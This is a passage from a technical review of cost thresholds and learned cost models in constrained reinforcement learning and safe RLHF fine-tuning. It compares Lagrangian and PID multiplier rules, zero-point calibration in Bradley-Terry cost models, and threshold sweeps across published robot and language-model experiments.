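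Small misses like these are normal, because noise can put the average cost above or below the threshold even after training has settled there. Under a strict pass-or-fail rule, a policy can then pass or fail because of a difference of half a hazard step per episode.

In Goal with a cost limit of 25, the PID rule had 1.9 more return than the plain rule and 5.3 more cost, so the two rules may only be at different points on the same cost-return frontier. In Circle with the same limit, the PID rule's return was 4.3 higher at a similar cost. The frontier is nearly flat there, so the small difference in cost can't explain the higher return. The plain rule's return in Circle also varied much more between seeds (a standard deviation of 10.3, against 1.0 for PID), which suggests that some of its runs failed.

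The study also tested only one PID setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. The plain rule's step size was 0.035, or 350 times the integral gain. With a steady violation of 15, the integral term would take about 670 updates to raise $\lambda$ by 1, and a full run lasted 1,750 training epochs. This slow response may explain why the PID rule's cost in Goal was 27.5 at a threshold of 10, close to its cost at a threshold of 25. The results therefore compare two particular settings and are weak evidence about PID control in general.

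### A threshold of zero

Costs in these tasks cannot be negative, so a threshold of zero allows no unsafe steps. *SB-TRPO* (2025) therefore sets every baseline's threshold to 0 to target policies that are safe with probability one.

The plain multiplier rule works badly at this setting. With $d = 0$ it becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta J_C ,$$

and since $J_C$ is never negative, $\lambda$ can never fall. A mistake early in training, or a random exploratory action later on, raises the penalty permanently. At $\eta = 0.035$, an average of just one unsafe step per episode adds 35 to $\lambda$ over 1,000 updates. No policy can have slack either, so the usual guarantee of a finite optimal multiplier does not apply.

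In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) lowered the threshold from the usual 25 to 0 on six Push tasks. PPO-Lagrangian pushed the box to the goal in at most 3% of test episodes on any task. The same method with TRPO succeeded in at most 11%. Low reward did not always mean low cost, since PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 54 on the harder task with the car. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rewards to unstable training. The one-way multiplier could be a cause, though they did not test this.

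The tasks were possible at that threshold. Yang and colleagues' own method succeeded in 55% to 88% of episodes, with an average cost below 0.5 on every task. It uses reinforcement learning only to choose where the robot should go next, and a planner to find a path around the obstacles. The planner receives noisy measurements of the obstacles' positions and knows which objects to avoid, so this is not an equal comparison of learning algorithms. The result still shows that, at close to zero cost, there were much better policies than the ones the Lagrangian methods found. A low return at a strict threshold is therefore weak evidence that safety and performance conflict in the task itself.

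The same pattern appeared with a physical robot arm that had to push a box around obstacles. Both methods had zero cost, but TRPO-Lagrangian succeeded in none of its ten attempts, while the planner-based method succeeded in eight.

Agents can still learn some tasks when the cost threshold is zero. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) set a target cost of zero for every safe-RL method in *GUARD*, a benchmark with 72 combinations of robot, task and constraint. All methods improved their reward during training, and TRPO-Lagrangian balanced reward and cost reasonably well across the tasks. But the Lagrangian methods rarely reached zero violations, and they gave up much of the reward with complex robots. They struggled to earn any reward with simulated arms.

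### What a comparison at one threshold can show

Li and colleagues set the cost threshold to 20 in every Safety-Gymnasium task. PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the true cost, had a return of 23.50 in Goal but only 1.81 in Push and 2.62 in Button. The other methods did no better in Push and Button, so Li and colleagues concluded that the test no longer revealed differences between the methods and recommended choosing a separate threshold for each task. Their Push and Button returns lie between those that Spoor and colleagues measured with the plain rule at thresholds of 10 and 25. Returns in these tasks were therefore very low at strict thresholds in two separate studies.

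A threshold can also be too loose to affect the policy. Tomilin and colleagues included ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, in their comparison at a threshold of 25. At the easiest difficulty level, PPO's cost was below 25 in two of the eight tasks, and in one of those it had the highest reward of all the methods that stayed below the threshold. Since PPO met the limit in these two tasks while ignoring cost, they don't test how well a method handles a constraint that affects the policy in this setting.

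The same cost threshold can be stricter in one version of a task than in another. CRAX keeps the threshold at 25 across three difficulty levels, although the harder levels may add hazards or restrict the robot's movements further. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest safe reward in two tasks at the easiest level. At the two harder levels, it met the threshold in every task but never had the highest safe reward. P3O, which raises a cost penalty when the policy violates the constraint, had the highest safe reward in two tasks at the easiest level and three at each of the harder levels. No method was best throughout. These changes resemble the reversals between thresholds that Spoor and colleagues found, but the levels also change the task itself, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributed.

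Rankings can change for reasons unrelated to safety. Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit PPO places on each policy update, reducing the setting from 0.3 to 0.1. In Push, this raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook a method that had been ahead of them. The number of seeds also affects how reliable a ranking is. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds and about ±22% with five. If each result comes from only two or three runs, it is hard to interpret a change in the best method between two thresholds.

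Results also depend on the threshold used for tuning. Simsir and colleagues chose a separate multiplier step size for each task, from 0.002 for Hopper to 0.12 for a humanoid robot, all at a threshold of 25. Those step sizes may not suit a threshold of 10. Their comparison also includes RESPO, which enforces a threshold of zero by design. If RESPO has a lower return or cost than methods allowed 25 units of cost, the difference would partly reflect its different threshold.

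A comparison at a single threshold can still show which method to prefer when a developer needs an average cost of at most 25 on a particular task, provided the researchers tuned every method for that setting and ran enough seeds. It does not show which method would lose the least reward if the threshold moved to 15, or if an error in the cost had the same effect.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least two thresholds per task, one where the measured frontier is steep and one where it is flatter:

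| Task | Recommended thresholds |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 15, 40 |
| Button | 50, 150 |
| Push | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5, 400 |

The usual threshold of 25 is not among the recommended values for any task. Most of the recommended values differ from the thresholds at which Spoor and colleagues compared the update rules, so their study does not show which rule is best at, for example, 15 or 40 in Goal. The recommendations also rely on the smoothed frontiers, which can put the steep region in the wrong place, as in Circle.

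Each threshold tested needs its own set of training runs. The 2,480 runs of Spoor and colleagues took about 57,000 core-hours. With a faster simulator, Tomilin and colleagues completed hundreds of runs of 500 million steps each in two weeks on one GPU. A policy that takes its remaining cost budget as an input, as Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Sauté RL*, could also cover several thresholds in one training run.

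## How a learned cost gets its zero point, and what a misplaced one does

Human comparisons show which of two responses is worse but not whether either is acceptable, so developers need more information to set a cost model's zero point. Even a cost model that correctly separates safe from unsafe responses can still give the wrong average cost.

### What comparisons leave open

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, adding any constant $b(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ leaves the training loss on comparisons unchanged, so a dataset with 1,000 prompts leaves 1,000 constants undetermined.

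Suppose one prompt asks for a bread recipe and another for instructions to build a bomb. Both answers about bread are safe and both answers about the bomb are harmful, but in each pair annotators usually find one answer somewhat worse. Scores of 1 for the worse answer and 0 for the other fit both pairs equally well, and adding a constant to both scores for a prompt does not change the fit. A neural network computes all its scores with the same weights, so the constants for different prompts will not be unrelated. But the comparisons contain no information about these constants, so they depend on the network's initial weights and on how it generalises.

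Comparing items across prompts would link the prompts' separate constants, and enough of these comparisons would leave only one constant for the whole dataset. Li and colleagues compare whole robot runs in this way. A single free constant is still enough to make a constraint meaningless, because changing it can move the average cost to either side of any threshold.

### The imagined borderline response

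Dai and colleagues fix the constants with the safe and unsafe labels that their annotators gave each response. They treat each label as one more comparison, between the real response, with cost $C$, and an imagined response $y_0$ exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with cost 0. An unsafe label means the real response is more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability $\sigma(C)$. A safe label means it is less harmful, which has probability $\sigma(-C)$. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because the calculation uses only its cost.

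Let $y_w$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an unsafe label and $-1$ for a safe one. The full loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_C = {} & -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\bigr)\bigr] \\ & - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(s_w C(x,y_w)\bigr) + \log \sigma\bigl(s_l C(x,y_l)\bigr)\bigr] \\ & + \mu_C\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(x,y)^2\bigr].\end{aligned}$$

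The first line ranks the two responses, the second places each relative to zero, and the third is a regularisation term that penalises large scores.

Labels locate the zero precisely only on prompts that have both safe and unsafe responses. Suppose two responses to a prompt have costs of 1 and 0 before the labels are used to set the zero. If the first is unsafe and the second is safe, the zero must fall between them. If both are safe, subtracting 2 makes both costs negative, as the labels require, but so does subtracting 10. Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, which often gave both safe and harmful answers to the same prompt. Such prompts probably become rarer as training makes the model safer.

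The cost models for the three training rounds ranked about three in four test pairs as the annotators had, and put 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of responses on the correct side of zero. The drop after the first round came when researchers began adding prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and responses to these may be harder to classify. A unified cost model, trained on data from all rounds, ranked 70.4% of pairs as the annotators had and put 85.8% of responses on the correct side of zero. Annotators agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time, so the ranking figures may be near the limit of what these data allow.

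The unified model's zero point also looks reasonable in aggregate. Alpaca-7B's responses fell almost evenly on either side of it, and annotators judged 53.1% of that model's responses harmful.

The rankings matter too. When Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. They point out that without the labels, the cost model could only be used with a fixed penalty weight, because there would be no meaningful violation for updating the multiplier.

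### Regularisation and the scale of the cost

The regularisation weight $\mu_C$ was 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the second and third. In the simple case of a prompt with one safe and one harmful response whose scores can vary freely, the loss without regularisation keeps falling as the two scores move apart, so their final size depends on when training stops. With $\mu_C = 0.01$, the scores settle at about −3.4 and +3.4, and with $\mu_C = 0.02$ they settle at about −2.9 and +2.9.

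The scale of the costs makes no difference at a threshold of 0, which Dai and colleagues used in the first round, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number does not change the sign of the average. Scale matters a great deal at their later threshold of −3. If every harmless response scores −3.4 and every harmful one scores +3.4, the constraint allows at most about 6% of responses to be harmful. If the scores are −2.9 and +2.9, even a model that never gives a harmful response violates the constraint.

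A misplaced zero has equally large effects in this example. Scoring every response 1 unit too low raises the permitted share of harmful responses from 6% to about 20%, and scoring them all 0.5 units too high makes the constraint impossible to meet.

Real cost models give a wider range of scores, partly because they also rank safe responses against each other. For a pair of safe responses, the same loss with $\mu_C = 0.01$ gives about −5.4 to the less harmful one and −2.5 to the other. A policy that always gave the second response would exceed a threshold of −3, even though annotators labelled that response safe.

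If the cost were learned from comparisons alone, regularisation would remove the free constants but put the zero in an arbitrary place. The squared penalty is smallest when the scores for each prompt average zero, so one of the two bread answers would have a positive cost and one of the two bomb answers would have a negative cost.

### Whether rankings can push a safe response above zero

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly et al., 2025) argues that this kind of cost model can misplace safe responses even when every label is correct. Five responses to a prompt form ten pairs but have only five labels, so the ranking terms could outweigh the labels.

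Their toy example has a very safe response with a fixed cost of $C_1 = -0.9$ and a second safe response, with cost $C_2$, that annotators consistently judge more harmful than the first. With $N$ ranking terms and $K$ label terms, the part of the loss that involves $C_2$ is

$$-N \log \sigma(C_2 - C_1) - K \log \sigma(-C_2).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{K} = \sigma(C_2)\bigl(1 + e^{C_2 - C_1}\bigr).$$

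With five responses, $N/K = 10/5 = 2$, and the solution is $C_2 \approx 0.1$. The second response is labeled safe, but its positive cost puts it on the unsafe side of zero.

The calculation counts each label once per response, whereas the loss that Dai and colleagues wrote down has two label terms for every pair. Five responses then produce ten ranking terms and twenty label terms, because each response appears in four pairs and its label counts each time. In the toy example, $N$ pairs give $C_2$ exactly $N$ ranking terms and $N$ label terms. The condition becomes

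$$\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(C_1 - C_2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_2 = \frac{C_1}{2} = -0.45 .$$

The second response stays on the safe side however many pairs there are.

This result holds beyond the toy example, as long as each response's cost can vary freely and annotators never rank a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one. Suppose the safe response with the highest cost had a positive cost, $C$. Each comparison that ranks it as more harmful than another safe response, with cost $C_j \le C$, pushes $C$ up with a force of $\sigma(C_j - C)$, which is at most 1/2. The label term from the same pair pushes $C$ down with a force of $\sigma(C)$, which is more than 1/2. Every other term involving $C$ also pushes it down, so the loss cannot be at its minimum.

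Fixing $C_1$ also matters because, if both scores can move, subtracting the same amount from each leaves the ranking term unchanged and improves both label terms. With two ranking terms for every label, as Pandit and colleagues assume, and a penalty of 0.01 on each squared score, the two scores settle at about −4.9 and −1.9.

A second example in the same paper reports a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model ordered correctly, with the safe response at −0.92 and the unsafe one at 2.61. But the example enters the safe response as $y_w$, which Dai and colleagues use for the more harmful response. With the responses in the correct positions, the loss is about 0.44.

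Cost models can still misplace safe responses for other reasons. Pandit and colleagues applied the Safe RLHF cost model to 1,000 responses from the model trained with it, and it classified only 94 as safe. Human experts judged at least 714 safe, so the cost model put more than 600 safe responses on the wrong side of zero. The researchers attribute this to the cost model's sensitivity to alarming words. In one case, the language model answered that a lock can't be picked without a lockpick and suggested a locksmith, and the response still scored 0.80. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 85.8% accuracy that Dai and colleagues measured, although the two groups used different prompts and judges.

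### Why a correct boundary does not give a correct mean

The constraint uses the average cost, which depends on how far each score lies from zero. Suppose a robot's true cost limit is 20. Its cost is 10 in eight of ten runs and 80 in the other two, where it gets stuck among the hazards. The average is 24, which exceeds the limit by 4.

A cost model might score the eight good runs −1 and the two bad ones +2.5. It puts every run on the correct side of zero and gets every comparison right, so both accuracy measures are 100%. But the average learned cost is $(8 \times (-1) + 2 \times 2.5)/10 = -0.3$, so the multiplier falls even though the policy is violating the constraint. The cost model has compressed the bad runs' costs more than the good runs', which has the same effect as a threshold that is too loose.

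The logistic loss encourages this compression. Once the scores of two runs differ by 4, the model gives the correct ranking a probability of 98%, and moving them further apart reduces the loss very little. If the labels contain no mistakes, they also carry no information about how far apart two costs are. Runs with costs of 22 and 80 are both worse than a run with a cost of 21, and the recorded comparison is the same in both cases.

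People disagree more often about close cases, so inconsistent human judgements contain some information about how far apart two items are. But a Bradley-Terry score measures how reliably people recognise one item as worse than another. Annotators may recognise an insult as harmful just as reliably as they recognise bomb instructions, though bomb instructions can do far more damage.

### Learning a robot's cost limit from labels

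Li and colleagues studied this problem in robot experiments, where the true costs are available for checking. Their method, PbCRL (Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning), learns a cost model from an annotator's labels. In these experiments the annotator is a program with access to the true costs, which labels which of two runs is worse and whether each run is within the true limit. The cost model learns only from these labels, and PPO-Lagrangian then trains the policy to keep the average learned cost at or below 0.

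In these tasks, costs tend to have a heavy right tail, meaning a few runs have much higher costs than the rest. Li and colleagues explain that a minor collision can start a chain of further failures. They argue that a standard Bradley-Terry cost model produces a more symmetric distribution and so underestimates the average cost.

Their remedy is a dead zone of width $\delta$ above zero. Safe runs should still score below 0, but unsafe runs should now score above $\delta$. The label terms become

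$$-\log \sigma(-\hat C) \ \text{ for a safe run}, \qquad -\log \sigma(\hat C - \delta) \ \text{ for an unsafe run},$$

where $\hat C$ is the run's learned cost. In terms of imagined comparisons, the borderline run has a score of 0 when the real run is safe and a score of $\delta$ when it is unsafe.

Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, gradient descent on this loss gives every unsafe run a higher score than the standard loss does. They conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier right tail. The proof treats each run's score as a free parameter and leaves out the ranking terms. Under the same assumptions, the increase in each unsafe run's score approaches $\delta$ as training continues and never exceeds it. The dead zone then acts as an offset for unsafe runs only, which raises the average score without widening the gap between a bad run and a disastrous one.

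Another term in the loss rewards the cost model for giving different runs different scores. It is the variance of the learned costs divided by the entropy, or unpredictability, of the preference labels. In the Goal task, removing this term lowered the return from 23.4 to 20.7 and hardly changed the final cost, but the cost fell more slowly. Halfway through training, it was 24.8 without the term and 18.4 with it. Some of this difference may be due only to the scale of the learned costs, since larger costs make the multiplier respond faster. Making the term ten times stronger reduced the return to 6.5.

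The cost model trains first on 18,000 labelled queries about stored runs, then on another 2,000 about the current policy's runs. During the second stage, the method adjusts $\delta$ until the share of runs with a positive learned cost matches the share with an unsafe label. This directly corrects the boundary between safe and unsafe runs, but corrects the average cost only indirectly. In both tasks where the researchers tested leaving out the second stage, the policy needed it to stay within the cost limit. Without it, the true cost was 22.70 in Goal (limit 20) and 37.48 in Push (limit 35).

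### True cost against the threshold

The comparison included PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true costs, which shows what is achievable when the constraint doesn't have to be learned. PPO-BT is a version of Safe RLHF for robots that uses the standard Bradley-Terry cost model. RLSF, which Reddy Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri introduced in *Safety through feedback in constrained RL* (2024), learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each state. Each entry is the average return over five seeds, with the true cost in brackets.

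| Task | True limit | True costs | PbCRL | PPO-BT | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 (20.70) | 23.41 (18.50) | 24.26 (26.97) | 5.78 (8.20) |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 (36.17) | 3.20 (34.86) | 4.09 (41.85) | 1.07 (20.05) |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 (38.25) | 8.73 (37.51) | 9.01 (50.78) | −2.01 (4.26) |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 (4.82) | 2,367 (4.66) | 2,494 (5.58) | 2,084 (3.26) |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 (4.88) | 2,659 (4.62) | 2,807 (4.91) | 2,415 (3.66) |
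| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 (5.03) | 5,247 (4.85) | 5,948 (5.89) | 4,816 (4.05) |

PPO-BT exceeded the true limit by 35% in Goal, 20% in Push and 27% in Button. In Goal and Button, the average learned cost ended at 0.12 and −0.51, close to its limit of 0, so the multiplier did not cause the excess there. In Push, the average learned cost ended at 1.62, so the policy did not fully meet the learned constraint either.

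The cost models' accuracy did not predict these errors. In Button, the PPO-BT cost model classified 82% of runs correctly and the PbCRL cost model 80%, yet PPO-BT's cost ended 10.8 above the true limit and PbCRL's ended 2.5 below it.

The evidence against the standard model is weaker in the running and walking tasks. In HalfCheetah and Humanoid, it exceeded the cost limit by less than 1, while the standard deviation across seeds was about 2. In Walker2d, it met the limit and had a higher return than PbCRL.

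RLSF failed in the opposite direction. It is given the true limit and compares the learned cost with it directly. In Goal, the average learned cost at the end of training was 89.5, against a limit of 20, although the true cost was only 8.2. In Button, the learned cost was 78.0 and the true cost 4.3. When the apparent violation is about 70, as in Goal, the usual update raises the multiplier after every batch, as it would under an infeasible threshold, and the policy loses reward to reduce a cost that is mostly overestimation. Li and colleagues attribute the overestimate to feedback on long stretches of behaviour. A label for a whole run does not show which of its 1,000 steps were unsafe, so small overestimates at many steps can add up to a large one.

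PbCRL had the most accurate average costs of the three learned methods in the navigation tasks, but an accurate average did not guarantee a good policy. In Push, its return was a third lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian with true costs, although their costs differed by only 1.3.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the Safe RLHF data. With the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, PbCRL won 82.1% of harmlessness comparisons and Safe RLHF won 76.5%. But their average costs on the shared cost model were nearly the same, −3.03 for PbCRL and −2.97 for Safe RLHF. This is weak evidence that the standard cost model underestimates average harm in language models, where no count of true harm is available.

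### How wide the dead zone should be

Li and colleagues tried four widths in two tasks. A width of 0 gives the standard label terms.

| $\delta$ | Goal return | Goal true cost (limit 20) | Push return | Push true cost (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.55 | 28.05 | 4.15 | 42.50 |
| 0.1 | 24.79 | 27.46 | 3.81 | 40.26 |
| 1 | 23.41 | 18.50 | 3.20 | 34.86 |
| 2 | 22.51 | 16.49 | 2.96 | 30.91 |

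A wider dead zone lowered the true cost in both tasks, as a stricter threshold would. The best width was 1 in both, which is encouraging, but the researchers could tell it was the best only because they knew the true costs. A developer with only labels could check the violation rate but would not see that a width of 0.1 left the average cost in Goal 37% over the limit.

In Goal, the cost model's accuracy rose slightly with each increase in width, from 84% to 88% at the overcautious setting of 2. Li and colleagues therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to move to become another. The distance between learned and true costs in Goal was 38.9 at a width of 0, 33.5 at 0.1, 16.8 at 1 and 29.1 at 2. Because this distance depends on a distribution's position and scale as well as its shape, a smaller value does not prove that the dead zone has restored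 the heavy tail.

Results from a driving simulator also raise doubts about the explanation. On a task with a blocked road, the distance was nearly the same for PbCRL (5.9) and PPO-BT (6.0), yet PbCRL met the limit of 0.1 with a cost of 0.07, while PPO-BT exceeded it. Wrong preference labels can also remove PbCRL's advantage in distance. In Goal, PbCRL's distance rose to 36.8 when 10% of labels were wrong, still well below PPO-BT's 60.1. With 30% wrong, it was 82.8, slightly worse than PPO-BT's 79.6.

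### Whether a lower threshold would do as well

A simpler remedy for underestimated costs is to train with a stricter limit. Li and colleagues trained PPO-BT on Goal with limits of 20, 18, 15 and 10 while the true limit stayed at 20. Stricter limits reduced the true cost, but the researchers judged the balance of return and cost worse than PbCRL's. They argue that moving the threshold only shifts the learned distribution and cannot correct its shape.

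The argument is right about the policy but too strong about the constraint. Suppose a robot has three ways of driving, and the true limit is 20:

| Driving style | Return | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Cuts corners | 14 | 30 | 1 |
| Reckless | 20 | 90 | 2 |

With true costs, the best policy drives carefully half the time and cuts corners the other half, for a return of 12. The learned costs have the correct order and signs, but they understate the cost of reckless driving. At a learned limit of 0, the best policy is reckless a third of the time, and its true cost is 36.7. Lowering the learned limit to −0.625 reduces the share of reckless runs to an eighth and brings the true cost down to exactly 20, which repairs the violation. But the return is then 11.25 instead of 12, because the policy still mixes in reckless runs rather than runs that cut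 corners.

A dead zone that adds the same amount to every unsafe run does no better here. Adding 5 to both unsafe scores also gives a true cost of 20 at a learned limit of 0, with the same policy and return of 11.25. To recover the lost return, the cost model has to learn that reckless driving is much worse than cutting corners. PbCRL may learn this in practice, because its network shares weights across runs and its other loss terms also affect the scores, but the proof does not show it.

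The gap in return is also small in Goal, where PPO-BT's return was 0.85 higher than PbCRL's, at a cost 8.5 higher. If lowering PPO-BT's cost limit reduced its return by more than 0.85, the shape of the learned cost is one possible reason. Another is that changing the limit probably also changed which runs were labeled unsafe for training.

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related test with known costs. It trained CDT, an existing method that learns from recorded runs, with targets of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the true limit. On one task, CDT with the 90% target got a normalised reward of 0.24 at a cost of 0.55, while the paper's own method got 0.48 at a cost of 0.58. Reducing the target from 80% to 70% did not lower the cost. A safety margin can thus be inefficient even when the cost has the right shape. The paper attributes this to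 CDT learning only from the few recorded runs with costs near the target.

The size of the shift is also hard to choose, because the error differs between tasks and limits. When Li and colleagues set the limit to 20 for every task, PPO-BT's excess cost in Button was 5.7, compared with 10.8 at a limit of 40. In Push, it was 8.2 at a limit of 20 and 6.9 at a limit of 35. A developer who can measure the true cost of some finished runs can lower the threshold until the average is right. Neither a lower threshold nor a dead zone provides a way to check the average when the developer has only safe and unsafe labels.

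## What different thresholds did in language-model fine-tuning

Few published experiments on language models change only the threshold. In those that do, a looser threshold gives a higher learned cost and, where reward was measured, a higher reward, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Safe RLHF, which has the best-known thresholds, changed them along with so many other settings that their separate effect is unknown.

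### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds, each starting from the previous round's model. Annotators flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, but much else changed too.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
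| Threshold $d$ | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on imitating the instruction data | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost-model regularisation | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| KL reference | Alpaca-7B | round-1 model | round-2 model |
| New prompts written to provoke harm | no | yes | yes |

Each round also had its own reward and cost models, so even the two thresholds of −3 are not exactly the same limit.

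Several of these changes could have reduced harm even if the threshold had stayed constant. The new prompts targeted weaknesses that researchers had found in the latest model. The lower imitation weight left the model freer to depart from the Alpaca answers, and resetting the KL reference had a similar effect. If the scores and the multiplier had stayed the same, three fully trained rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would have ended at the same policy as one round at $\beta \approx 0.033$.

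Human raters also found the final model much more helpful than Alpaca-7B. Its Elo score, a rating calculated from pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, raters would prefer it about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. A stricter threshold cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the gain in helpfulness must have come from the training itself or from the other changes.

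The second and third rounds had the same threshold, but the second left fewer responses with a cost above zero, while the third moved responses towards higher reward and kept most of them harmless. Dai and colleagues explain that the model was already safe enough by the third round, so training maintained its harmlessness without increasing it. Resetting the KL reference may also have contributed, because it lets the policy move further towards higher reward while the average cost stays at the threshold.

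### Why the threshold was below zero

In slides for the 2024 ICLR conference, Dai and colleagues describe the setting as "A hyper-parameter to overshoot the constraint". An average cost of −3 leaves less room for individual responses with costs above zero than an average of zero would. Dai and colleagues don't explain in the paper or the slides why the margin is 3.

A model can meet a limit on average cost even when many of its responses exceed that limit. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a cost limit of 0. The model they judged best met the limit with an average cost of −0.58, but the costs of its responses had a spread of 16.7, apparently a standard deviation. If the costs were normally distributed, about 49% of responses would have costs above zero.

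### What fixed penalty weights show

Dai and colleagues also trained models with fixed penalty weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare their responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less made the models more helpful but less harmless, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but improved on Alpaca-7B less than Safe RLHF did.

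These runs test the threshold indirectly. In theory, a policy trained to its optimum with a fixed weight is also the best policy for a threshold equal to its average cost. The seven weights therefore correspond to seven thresholds, and the results confirm that the policy can change from too permissive to too cautious across that range.

These results do not show that Safe RLHF's threshold was well chosen. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should produce the same policy as the adjustable multiplier, so Safe RLHF's advantage must have another source. The seven fixed weights may not have included the right one, since none was between 2 and 5, or changing the multiplier during training may have led training along a better path.

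Liu and colleagues give figures for a similar comparison built on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without reinforcement learning. For each multiplier, they scored responses by reward minus cost weighted by the multiplier, generated new preferences from those scores and ran DPO on them. Ordinary DPO, which ignores cost, had an average reward of 6.16 and an average cost of 12.45. A multiplier of 0.4 gave a reward of 4.26 and a cost of −0.58, and a multiplier of 1 gave 2.90 and −9.47.

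Raising the multiplier from 0.4 to 1 therefore lowered the reward by about 0.15 per unit of cost reduction. At the exact optimum, the objective, which includes the KL penalty, would fall by 0.4 to 1 per unit. The KL penalty may explain the difference, because it increases as the policy moves away from the reference model. Training on a fixed set of responses may also have failed to reach the best policy.

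The one-shot experiment by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, is the clearest evidence of this kind from fine-tuning, because the trained models' average costs were close to the predicted ones.

### Experiments that moved the threshold itself

Two experiments varied only the threshold. In the first, Chittepu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B without further training. They sampled 20 responses to each prompt and selected the one with the highest reward minus weighted cost. For each threshold, they calculated the multiplier from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. In the second, Du and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Alpaca-7B with a form of DPO and updated the multiplier during training.

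The table shows both, along with Liu and colleagues' fixed-multiplier runs. Harmful responses have positive costs throughout, so the signs of Du and colleagues' harmlessness scores are reversed.

| Set-up | Threshold | Multiplier | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20, Llama-3.2-3B | −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 | not reported |
| | −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 | not reported |
| | −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 | not reported |
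| | −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 | not reported |
| | −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 | not reported |
| | −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 | not reported |
| | −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 | not reported |
| | −5.00 | infeasible | – | – |
| Primal-dual DPO, Alpaca-7B (as printed) | 1.4 | not reported | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| | 1.495 | not reported | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| | 1.5 | not reported | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| | 1.6 | not reported | 5.63 | 1.66 |
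| Constrained DPO, Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0.4 (fixed) | −0.58 | 4.26 |
| | 0 | 1 (fixed) | −9.47 | 2.90 |

The best-of-20 results closely follow the theory. Thresholds of −2 and −3 have no effect, because the responses chosen for reward alone already have an average cost of −3.50. Below that, the multiplier rises faster as the threshold tightens. It increases by 0.8 per unit of tightening between −3.5 and −3.75, by 4.2 per unit between −4 and −4.25, and by 63 per unit between −4.25 and −4.5. In the last step, it grows tenfold while the average cost falls by only 0.14. Few of the 20 responses to each prompt can be less harmful than the one already chosen.

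The effect of an error in the zero point would depend heavily on the threshold. If the cost model scored every response half a unit too high, a threshold of −4 would act like one of −4.5, and the multiplier would be 17.4 instead of 0.6. If the scores were one unit too high, the threshold of −4 would be infeasible. At a threshold of −2, neither error would change anything.

The average cost is about 0.13 below the threshold in most of the rows where the constraint has an effect. This gap is probably deliberate caution, since Chittepu and colleagues recalculated the multiplier on 10,000 random resamples of their prompts and used a value near the top of the resulting range.

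This experiment did not train a model, so it shows how the threshold affects the choice of response but not how it would affect training. Fine-tuning might also reach costs that 20 samples from the original model cannot. The researchers fine-tuned the same model with Safe RLHF at a threshold of −4, and the result had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all their methods. They did not repeat the fine-tuning at other thresholds.

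### A fine-tuning sweep with a probable error

The four runs of Du and colleagues are harder to interpret. Each started from a model already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2 and lasted only 20 updates, and the printed results conflict with the rest of the paper. At a threshold of 1.495, the model is far worse on both reward and cost than one trained with a fixed multiplier of 3, which had a reward of 0.14 and a cost of −10.60 on the same test. Yet Du and colleagues chose 1.495 because it gave a good balance, and report that adjusting the multiplier improved their results significantly.

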